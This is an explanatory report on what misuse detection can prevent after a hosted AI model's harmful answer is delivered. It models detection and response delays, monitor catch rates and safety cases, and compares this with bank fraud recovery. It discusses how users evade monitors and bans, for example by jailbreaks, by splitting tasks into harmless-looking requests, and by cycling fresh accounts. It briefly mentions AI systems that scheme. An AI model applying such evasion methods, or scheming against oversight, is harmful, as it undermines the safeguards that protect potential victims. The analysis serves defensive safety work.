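# What misuse detection after the response has been delivered can still prevent

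## What can still be prevented once a harmful answer is out

Misuse detection is the work of finding users who get a model to help them do harm. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their most capable models on their own servers. The models answer users' requests or, when working as agents, run code, open web pages and send email for them. Some users want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. The companies try to stop that help before it reaches anyone, but they don't always succeed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyber intrusions and scams to surveillance and biological misuse. In many of the cyber cases, Claude had already built tools or sorted stolen data by the time the company cut the users off.

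Late detection means recognising misuse after the model's harmful answer has reached the user. Live blocking means checking a request or an answer before delivery and stopping it if the check finds it harmful. Late detection can still prevent harm because the answer is seldom the harm itself. Someone still has to use it, often with more help, against a target that may not yet know of the danger. What a company can do before the answer is used depends on the answer's uplift, the specialist term for the difference AI help makes to what a person can do, or to how fast or widely they can do it.

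### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks for working code to break into a company's network without making clear whose network it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes the stages such a request passes through.

The first safeguard against a dangerous request is the model's own training to refuse it. Users try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to help anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests with its other safeguards off and drew the prompts from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the rates describe hard cases and are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

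If the model starts to comply, classifiers can still block the answer. These are models that score requests, answers or accounts for signs of misuse. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI's classifiers read the activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it writes. When these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for material related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged answers by threat type and blocks the high-risk ones.

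Late detection begins once code has passed all of these checks and reached the user. OpenAI may escalate an account that crosses its risk thresholds for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, for review by a person. Depending on the outcome, it can add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, remove access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend the account. The heaviest of these sanctions is an account ban, which withdraws the user's access and ideally covers every account linked to that user. OpenAI may also make a referral, which means it decides on its own to report a user to the police or another authority.

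When an agent is partway through a harmful task, detection can still prevent the harm it hasn't yet done. For example, a flag halfway through an intrusion comes too late to protect the passwords the agent has already collected, but it can still help protect the files the agent hasn't copied. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The paper credits a monitor only if it raises its first flag inside that window, because a later flag may come too late to help, as when data has been stolen and can't be recalled.

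How much damage a late discovery can prevent depends on three intervals. Time to harm runs from delivery of the answer to the damage it contributes to. Detection delay runs from delivery until someone recognises the misuse, and response delay runs from then until an action takes effect. A company can prevent a particular piece of damage only if detection delay and response delay together are shorter than the time to harm.

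### Why some misuse surfaces late

Live blocking has improved a great deal. In the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent more than 1,700 hours on a classifier-guarded model without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here means a single technique that reliably draws detailed answers to all the test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. In an earlier public challenge, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past prototype classifiers on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions. Four of them got through all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more of effort.

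Safeguards also missed some harmful requests in other tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they had ten attempts. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The answers that got through were not necessarily all dangerous; SecureBio had noted that such answers from the previous model varied considerably in risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible.

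A company could block more requests, but it would also block more legitimate users. Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, which are useful to both defenders and attackers. A security consultant testing a client's network and an attacker breaking into it may type identical words. According to Anthropic's account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the difference is context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text of a request rarely establishes either. Know-your-customer checks, which tie an account to a real person or organisation, supply some of this context, and OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted users wider access.

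For everyone else, the provider has to choose between blocking some legitimate requests and letting some harmful ones through. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, knowing that many legitimate users would lose out. After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Few providers could be this strict on every subject, so they will choose to let ambiguous requests through, and some of those will be harmful.

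Live checks are also limited by how long a user will wait for a reply and how much computing power each check uses. Later review avoids both limits. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers outside the live exchange to look for jailbreaks that its faster ones missed.

More computing power does not help if the evidence has not accumulated yet. OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations because a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful workflow. Someone might ask on Monday how a login system works, on Wednesday for a script that tests many passwords, and on Friday, from another account, how to compress and move large files. Each request may look harmless on its own. Pramod and colleagues found that even monitors that were good at telling harmful transcripts from benign ones did poorly at locating the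 point where a divided task turned harmful. In such cases, the earliest answers will often have been delivered before anyone could fairly have called them misuse.

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that trained reviewers read flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. Cases that point to serious real-world harm then get a more in-depth investigation. These steps guard against punishing innocent users, such as a novelist or a worried parent, but they add to the delay. Reviewers can also only read what the company has kept, and some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Live classifiers can still check that traffic as it passes, but a reviewer looking a week later may find very little.

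### What is lost and what is still open

Once a user has the information, code or file, the provider cannot take it back. Closing the account does not delete a script from the user's disk or a procedure from their notes, and if the answer was complete and quick to use, the damage may follow within minutes. Detection can still help to prevent the same user from getting further help, interrupt the real-world steps that user still has to take, reduce damage by warning targets, stop the next use of the same method, and deter people who have not yet tried.

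Further help matters most when the harmful project is long. Anthropic expects that people without expertise who set out to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology and chemistry, and worries more about repeated, tailored troubleshooting than about one answer slipping through. If the companies are right, a ban in the third week would deny the user most of the help they would otherwise have received. But both treat this as a working assumption. Anthropic grants that a novice might get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without the model, and says that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. It judges those threats less likely and left them out of its main analysis. The case for late detection in these domains depends heavily on that judgement.

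A user who has all the help they need from a model may still have to buy materials, recruit someone, travel or move money. The AI company has no control over these steps, but the police or a supplier might. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and it does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time. Such a referral can interrupt a plan even when the user no longer needs the model.

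Targets can also act if someone warns them. A firm can change stolen passwords, and a software maker can fix a flaw before more attackers exploit it. A warning can still help after a break-in, because intruders often do further harm once they have stolen data. Anthropic describes some who resell access, and others who use what they took from a software supplier to reach its customers, then threaten to leak or sell the data of both unless the supplier pays. A warning can't undo the theft, but it may give the customers time to prepare.

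Detecting misuse after a response has been delivered can still prevent later uses of the same method, however quickly the first user acts. A jailbreak that worked once will probably work again, for its inventor or for anyone who learns of it, until the company fixes the weakness. Anthropic reports that it can often do so within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while attacks that expose a fundamental weakness take weeks to months. The benefit depends on how many people could have used the method and what they would have gained. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks similarly scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. Detecting a public, easily repeated jailbreak can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even when it is too late to help the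 first victim.

The last of the five is deterrence. People who are still undecided may give up if they expect a company to notice, close their accounts and perhaps identify them to the police. This is the hardest of the five to observe, because a person who gives up leaves no conversation to review.

The companies' own procedures match these opportunities for prevention fairly closely. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Disrupting means banning the accounts involved, strengthening means improving classifiers and policies to prevent similar misuse, and sharing means giving the findings to governments, partners and the public. Only the ban acts directly on the original user, and much of the remaining benefit goes to other people.

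### Why the method needs a hosted model

These measures work only when the provider runs the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. Nobody reviews those conversations, and the developer cannot close an account or add a new classifier to a copy it does not control. Others can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out, and a released model cannot be recalled. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by the research institute IISD, also describes misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and to trace. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model to its customers can still keep records and ban people, much as OpenAI does, because it operates the computers the model runs on.

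Downloadable models also limit what a ban on a hosted service can achieve, because a blocked or deterred user can move to another account, another provider or a model of their own (displacement). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure comes from an index of general capability, so the gap in a particular dangerous skill may be wider or narrower. Downloadable models are already good enough to do damage in some cyber work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

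Even so, the operators in Anthropic's September report, including suspected state-sponsored groups, used Claude when they could have downloaded another model. They seem to have found the hosted model worth the risk of detection. Anthropic sees only its own users and cannot count those who chose to run a model privately instead. A banned user who can run a substitute loses the difference between the two models, plus the time and money spent switching. That difference may be large for a model released last week but small for one that has been out for six months.

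## Working out how much harm is still ahead

By the time a company recognises misuse, the damage may be over or it may be months away. To estimate how much late detection prevents across many such cases, a company or regulator can multiply three numbers:

share of harm prevented = chance of detection × chance that detection delay plus response delay is shorter than time to harm × effectiveness of the action

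Effectiveness here means the share of the remaining harm that a ban, warning or referral stops when it arrives in time. It has to allow for displacement. If a ban closes every account and half of the users carry on just as well with another model, the ban is at most 50% effective.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites use nearly the same calculation. In *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, a report for the US government's Sandia laboratories, Gordon and Wyss (2005) multiply the probability that guards interrupt an intruder by the probability that they then stop him. Sandia's *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines interruption as guards arriving before the intruder has finished.

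In *Path Analysis*, a Sandia training exercise, students trace a saboteur's route to a store of plutonium. If the guards need 146 seconds to respond, they have a 0.54 chance of interrupting him. Cutting the response to 90 seconds raises the chance to 0.88, and adding obstacles that delay him by two minutes raises it to 0.99. Students also look for the critical detection point, the last place on the route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. The system is certain to detect the saboteur at the plutonium, but by then he has set his explosives. A high detection rate can therefore mean very little unless someone also reports when the detections happen.

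Winn Schwartau, writing in Cyber Defense Magazine, gives the corresponding rule for computer security as P > D + R, meaning that protection has to last longer than detection and reaction combined. For an AI company, P is the time the user's remaining steps take.

### A worked example

Suppose a company detects 60% of misuse and its action takes effect three days after the answer is delivered. Suppose also that time to harm follows an exponential distribution, the simplest choice, which means that as long as the harm hasn't happened, the chance that it happens the next day stays the same. The chance of acting in time is then e^(−delay ÷ mean time to harm). The last column also assumes that the action works 30% of the time.

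| Mean time to harm | Chance of acting in time | After 60% detection | After 30% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 30 days | 0.90 | 54% | 16% |
| 180 days | 0.98 | 59% | 18% |

A three-day delay prevents almost none of the harm that takes four hours, but is nearly as good as instant action against harm that takes a month. The share prevented hardly changes between 30-day and 180-day harms, because detection and the effectiveness of the action cap it at 18%. If a company facing 30-day harms halved its delay, the share would rise from 16% to 17%, while doubling the effectiveness of its action would raise it to 33%. For four-hour harms, improving the action doesn't help until the total delay falls to hours, and a one-hour delay would bring the share prevented to 14%. Evidence about how long real cyber and biological misuse projects take is needed to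 tell which of these cases they resemble.

The exponential assumption distorts these figures and can make them too high or too low. It implies that someone who has worked for three weeks is, on average, as far from causing damage as someone who began this morning. It also puts about a tenth of the damage from a 30-day project in the first three days, which is implausible if the user has to order equipment and wait for it. Gordon and Wyss used a normal distribution for intruders' task times, with a standard deviation of roughly 30% of the mean. With that choice, a three-day response would finish before a 30-day project 99.9% of the time.

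The opposite error, overestimating how much harm can still be prevented, is more dangerous. Imagine that nine out of ten harmful answers lead to damage within four hours and the tenth leads to damage after 300 days. The mean time to harm is again about 30 days, yet a three-day response arrives in time for only one case in ten. Such averages will be common wherever a company groups quick frauds with long projects. It would do better to estimate, for each type of misuse, what share of the damage occurs before it can respond. It should also weight the cases by damage, since one late extortion may do more damage than the nine earlier frauds.

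Delays vary too. If the three days are an average and delays are exponentially distributed, the company acts in time for about 5% of the four-hour harms, because it catches a few of them within minutes. The average delay alone doesn't show these cases.

The multiplication also goes wrong if the easiest users to catch are the least dangerous. A careless user who states a criminal purpose may be quick to detect but unlikely to succeed, so counting that person as 60% of a prevented attack would overstate how much harm the company prevented. Some detections will come from victims' reports. These reports belong in the detection rate, but the company must also include their long delays, or it will take credit for noticing damage that has already happened.

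### Harm that continues

Much misuse does damage gradually. Suppose a fraud campaign would run for 21 days and a company acts against it at the end of day 7. If the harm is spread evenly, a third of it has already happened, and the company can prevent at most the other two thirds. It may prevent less, because the action may fail or the fraudster may move elsewhere. With a 60% chance of detection and a 30% chance that the action works, the expected reduction is 12% of the campaign's total harm.

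Harm is seldom spread evenly over a campaign. An intruder who copies the most valuable files first might do 80% of the damage in the first week, leaving only 20% to prevent. An extortionist who spends three weeks preparing and encrypts the victim's files on the last day has done almost no damage by day 7, so nearly all of it is still preventable. To use the calculation, an investigator therefore needs some idea of when in the campaign the losses occur, because the number of days left is a poor guide to how much harm remains.

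### Counting answers instead of days

A ban can only prevent harm by denying the user further help, so for bans it often makes more sense to count answers. Suppose that a user needs N harmful answers to complete a project, that a monitor flags each one with probability p, and that the ban takes effect after the user has received k more answers. The user finishes if the monitor misses every one of the first N − k − 1 answers, since a flag after that comes too late. If the flags are independent of one another, the chance of finishing is:

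(1 − p)^(N − k − 1)

With p = 0.1 and k = 5, a user who needs six or fewer answers always finishes, one who needs 10 finishes about 66% of the time, and one who needs 100 finishes 0.005% of the time. The table keeps k at 5 and varies p and the number of answers needed.

| Answers needed | 2% flagged | 5% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 81% | 66% |
| 30 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| 100 | 15% | 0.8% | 0.005% |

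This is why a mediocre monitor can be enough against long projects. Anthropic expects that a novice weapon-builder would need dozens of queries. That is close to the middle row, where the result depends heavily on how good the monitor is.

The value of k depends on how fast the user works. Someone who asks three harmful questions a day receives nine more answers during a three-day delay. That makes little difference to a 100-answer project, but it is enough to complete a 10-answer one. A user running an agent may get through hundreds of steps in the same three days. Companies can reduce k without a faster review if they suspend the account while a person looks at it, but some innocent users will then lose access for a while.

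The independence assumption makes the monitor look more effective than it is. Suppose it flags 19% of the answers given to clumsy users and 1% of those given to careful ones, and that half of the misusers are careful. The average is still 10%, but 19% of the misusers who need 100 answers finish, rather than 0.005%. If the monitor never flags careful users, half of the misusers finish. Repeated requests help the monitor only if it has a real chance of flagging each one, and a phrasing that gets past it once will probably get past it again.

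The value of p also changes from one answer to the next. When a user splits a project into harmless-looking questions, a monitor that keeps a record of the earlier ones can become more likely to flag the user as they add up. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found this approach promising in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. In the formula, p then starts near zero and rises, so the early answers are unlikely to be flagged. The flag tends to come late in the project, when the k answers that follow it matter most.

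New accounts undermine the calculation more than any of this. With p = 0.1 and k = 5, an account yields 15 answers on average before the ban lands, so a user who needs 100 answers and can open a fresh account each time will finish after about seven accounts. A more careful user can avoid bans altogether by taking six answers from each account and abandoning it, which requires 17 accounts. In both cases the user is limited by the cost of an account multiplied by the number needed, rather than by the 0.005% chance of finishing with one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for live blocking, where a defence that watches for combinations of requests needs further help, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new one. How often companies manage to link a banned user's accounts is an empirical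 question.

### From red-team tests to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a fuller model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks attempting to cause large-scale harm. It measures nearly everything in time, on the reasoning that an assistant creates risk by saving novices time and safeguards reduce that risk by slowing them down.

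The calculation begins with a world in which nobody has the assistant. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the expected damage from each success (D) and how long people are willing to keep trying. They also draw a time-cost curve, which gives the chance of success, p(t), for someone who has invested time t. Writing f(t) for the distribution of the time people invest, the annual risk is:

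risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

This is the average chance of success, adjusted for how soon people give up, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

The experts then draw a new time-cost curve for a novice using the assistant without safeguards, based partly on tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities. On this curve, the novice reaches any given chance of success sooner. The experts also estimate Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day if the assistant answered all of them.

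The developer then measures the safeguards. Red-teamers receive a set of requests that represents the path to harm and try to get useful answers to as many as they can. Graders score each answer against what the unguarded assistant would have given. The result is E(r), the total time a person must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered. Clymer and colleagues add this time to the curve:

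chance of success with safeguards at time r/Q + E(r) = chance of success without safeguards at time r/Q

Suppose a novice using the assistant without safeguards would make two requests a day and have a 10% chance of success after 30 days, or 60 requests. If getting those 60 requests past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance on day 75. Anyone who would have given up after two months never gets that far. Putting the shifted curve into the risk formula gives the risk with safeguards, and subtracting the risk without any assistant gives the uplift.

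Equation 2 in the paper, for the risk without an assistant, mistakenly uses the curve for the unguarded assistant. The surrounding text shows that it should use the no-assistant curve. If someone rebuilt the model with the printed equation, the uplift could never be positive, and every safeguarded model would seem harmless.

The developer estimates how much bans slow a user down in a separate "ban evaluation". If it banned its red-teamers during the main test, they would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be erratic. So the developer only tells them when they would have lost the account, and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the know-your-customer checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. In the earlier example, a user who needed 100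 answers would be banned about six times. This would add about a month to the project if each ban took five days to get around, or about an hour if a new account took ten minutes.

All this describes a steady state. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak disables the safeguards while novices, who started at random times, are partway through their attempts. After the jailbreak, each novice's chance of success rises from the level already reached, as fast as the unguarded assistant allows. Overall risk rises gradually because most novices still have a lot of work to do. In the paper's example, risk takes three months to pass the developer's threshold, so a developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below it.

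The paper uses illustrative parameters and describes the one-month limit as arbitrary, so the two months to spare aren't evidence about any real model. Even below the threshold, a person who was nearly finished when the jailbreak appeared could succeed in the first week. The calculation shows only that the expected harm stays within what the developer had decided to accept.

The start of the month is somewhat ambiguous. In a footnote, the month covers both noticing and reducing the risk, but in the safety case itself, the developer acts within a month of identifying the risk, which leaves out the detection delay. If a group used a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before anyone noticed, a one-month repair would finish after the three months were up. Clymer and colleagues try to shorten this delay by having the red team work throughout the deployment and search forums and black markets for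 new jailbreaks.

The model probably understates some risks by treating time as the only thing an assistant changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) looked separately at the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. An assistant that makes each attack more damaging would raise D, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed. They also assume that releasing a jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts, but a widely publicised one might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

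Clymer and colleagues' argument works for harms that require a good deal of interaction over days or weeks. Its most important gap, which they leave to future work, is harm that takes only a few requests or follows quickly, because a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. A discussion of *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the extreme example of someone who could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers, against whom no amount of surveillance would help.

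### Whether monitoring can replace robust live blocking

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written mainly by Ryan Greenblatt in January 2024, argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if users could still jailbreak its models. The leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2, did not reliably resist jailbreaks. Greenblatt proposed making persistent misuse very likely to end in a ban and a police investigation.

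For biology, the company would first remove the relevant material from the main model's training data. Users who needed it could apply for a separate model by showing a passport or similar ID. Several monitors would watch this model, some seeing only the question or only the answer, so that one trick would be unlikely to fool them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious queries. The company would permanently ban anyone the experts caught attempting bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI. The model would still refuse dangerous requests, but it would not have to do so more reliably than existing models.

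The case for the plan is largely that a user who needs many answers gives the monitors many chances to catch them. Greenblatt supposed that a catastrophe required 100 queries and that the monitors had a 5% chance of catching each one. The company would then catch the user before the catastrophe 99.4% of the time. This figure comes from the answer-count formula with k = 0, which assumes that the company stops the user at once. If the ban came 50 queries after detection, the figure would be 92%. Redwood Research anticipated this problem and suggested pausing users who had many queries waiting for human review.

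Even a 99.4% chance of catching each person may be too low if many people try, since about one in 200 would succeed. Greenblatt's answer was that the company would notice the other attempts, and that once more than three FBI investigations were open, it should shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable. That works if the monitors really catch 5% of queries. But if they caught only 0.5%, 61% of the users would finish, and the company could expect between four and five successes for every three people it caught, so the rule would trigger after the catastrophe. The company therefore needs to test the monitors against skilled opponents before relying on them. Redwood Research proposed using red teams of biologists and AI specialists, and requiring that the monitors be very likely to catch them within about 50 varied queries.

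Greenblatt thought misuse for cybercrime could go on longer before it had to be stopped. Many people already hack for a living, so AI would mostly add to the harm by making their labour cheaper, and keeping the damage below $100 million might only require stopping misuse before it reached 100,000 queries. The estimate depends on AI not being vastly better than human hackers. It also concerns total damage, so an individual victim could still suffer a serious break-in before the misuse was stopped.

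Most of the disagreement is about N, the number of answers a user needs. Greenblatt assumed that bioterrorists would need at least hundreds of queries, but acknowledged that between one and 30 might be enough if the model sometimes gave exceptionally good answers. Greenblatt thought this unlikely but said that it might be a crux. It is a crux, because with the same 5% monitor and an immediate ban, a user who needs 30 answers finishes 23% of the time, and one who needs 10 finishes 63% of the time.

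One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, expected N to fall as models improved. A model better than any human expert might make real progress on a weapon from a handful of queries. It would also attract governments and other well-resourced attackers, who have little reason to misuse a model that is no better than the experts they can hire. The commenter supported the plan for the near term but doubted that it would keep working. Greenblatt largely agreed, and replied that such models might arrive only after AI had transformed the world in other ways. If specialised design tools arrived sooner, a human might have to screen every request to them, which would be a manual form of live blocking.

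Other commenters worried about what would happen outside the company. One argued that biology students would avoid a service that might ban them by mistake, which would reward competitors with weaker monitoring. Another said that the hard part was open-weight models. Greenblatt agreed that the plan did not address them and added a note to the post.

Others also hold that detection matters more than prevention, although not always for the same reasons. Boaz Barak made this one of the theses of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* in January 2025. One respondent agreed with the thesis but objected to the essay's focus on users' harmful requests, which the respondent thought were a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. The respondent valued detection mainly for catching an AI that was itself scheming. That reason does not support letting a dangerous answer through and looking for the user afterwards.

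Since 2024, live blocking at some companies has become much stronger than Greenblatt was willing to count on. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on flagship models in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains, covering cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When an expert chose the combinations, they found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so the two stronger models may still have weaknesses that a patient attacker could find. A person blocked by one company can also try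 another, and a company whose safeguards can be broken for $58 would have to rely far more on detecting misuse after the response has been delivered.

Live blocking and monitoring reinforce each other. If a user needs 10 answers, a monitor catches 5% of requests, and the model answers everything, the user finishes 63% of the time. If live blocking stops 80% of requests, the user has to make about 50 to get 10 answers, and each blocked request is another chance to get caught. With the same monitor, only about 10% of such users would finish. In practice the monitor should catch more than 5%, since a run of blocked requests is itself suspicious. The gain is smallest for someone who needs a single answer, since a ban after that answer comes too late.

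## How payment fraud teams divide live checks from later review

Banks also have to decide which payments to stop immediately and which to investigate later, and they can measure the results in money. Their figures give some idea of how much later review can save after the first check has failed.

### Scoring a payment

When a shopper taps a card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has a second or two to answer. In a few dozen milliseconds of that time, a model scores the payment for fraud risk. It compares the amount, shop, location and device with the customer's earlier spending and looks for signs of theft, such as a run of tiny purchases that test whether a stolen card still works. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with the highest. For scores in between, it can ask for a one-time passcode or hold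 the payment while someone contacts the customer.

According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted. Authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer persuades the customer to send the money, is harder to spot because the customer is using their own phone and the right passcode. The bank has to look for other signs, such as a receiving account that has recently begun to take in money from strangers. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff talk to the customer. Firms interviewed for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned, called this "breaking the spell".

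A conversation like that takes much longer than a few milliseconds, and UK law used to leave banks little time for it. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) gave them more for sterling transfers within the country. A bank can now hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but for no longer than its enquiries require. To do so, it must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the first business day after it receives the order, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. It must also cover any charges or interest the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes through.

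### What happens after approval

Analysts review some approved payments and may notice, for example, that ten customers have paid the same new account. Other cases come from customers who find a payment they didn't make or realise that an investment was a scam. The bank can close accounts that received stolen money, and it uses confirmed frauds to retrain its model. Its chances of recovering the money depend on how the customer paid.

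Card payments are the easiest to reverse. If a customer disputes one, the issuing bank can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop's bank and usually from the shop. The shop can contest it, for instance by proving delivery. A chargeback can work weeks or months after the purchase because the bank can still collect from the shop's bank. But if the shop has already sent the goods to a thief, the chargeback only moves the loss from the customer to the shop.

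To recover a bank transfer, the sending bank issues a recall request, which asks the receiving bank to return whatever money is left. The fraudster may already have moved the money through several accounts. Law360's *Strategies For Wire Fraud Prevention As Risk Is On The Rise* puts the usual limit for reversing a US wire at 24 hours. Banks have even less time to act on instant transfers. Nobody can recall a completed cryptocurrency payment, but an exchange may be able to freeze the coins if they reach an account it controls.

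The most detailed official figures on late recovery come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The Recovery Asset Team at the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, a success rate of 58%. For transfers within the United States, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61%. Subtracting the domestic cases from the total leaves a rate of about 52% for transfers abroad.

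These rates apply only to cases the team took on, which are likely to be more promising than most. In 2019, an international case had to involve at least $50,000 and a wire transfer less than 72 hours old (ALTA, *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?*, 2019). Tom's Hardware puts losses reported to the FBI in 2025 at about $21 billion, so the team's freezes covered roughly 3% of them. More than half of the losses, $11.4 billion, moved in cryptocurrency.

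Freezing money is also only one step towards returning it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen funds that have left the country. These requests are most likely to succeed if the victim reports the transfer within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* shows that victims reported $362.6 million to this programme. Foreign partners froze half of it, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26%. *DOJ Scam Crackdown Reaches 800 Defendants and Freezes $1 Billion in Crypto* (Stone, 2026) noted in November that courts still had to approve forfeiture before victims could receive any of the $1 billion.

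Late detection works better when the fraudster tries again. In March 2025, the FBI's team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri. A month later, an Oregon city office was tricked into wiring more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the sending bank recalled it.

The FBI also runs Operation Level Up, which looks for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warns them. It reached 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved victims $226 million that year. This figure is less certain than the amount in a frozen account, since it depends on how much the victims would otherwise have sent.

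### Refunding the victims

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic authorised push payment (APP) fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that by March 2026 victims had received £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days.

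Most of the money refunded to victims came from payment firms. Frontier Economics found that sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. A refund compensates the victim, but the fraudster usually keeps the stolen money.

The rule may still have reduced fraud by making missed fraud more expensive for firms. APP fraud over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It relied partly on the finding that fraud fell most at firms that had started with the highest rates. The rule could explain that pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. Some interviewees gave more direct evidence, including one firm that called the refund requirement "the main driver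 behind the investment" in its new controls.

Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses from international APP scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule took effect. Frontier Economics could not work out how much of either increase was displacement.

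### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also report suspicions to the government, but much more slowly. A US bank has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it suspects that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve crime. It has 30 days from detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, but it must telephone the authorities immediately about urgent cases such as ongoing money laundering. A report filed on day 30 is very unlikely to recover the payment that prompted it, and is mainly used to investigate the people involved.

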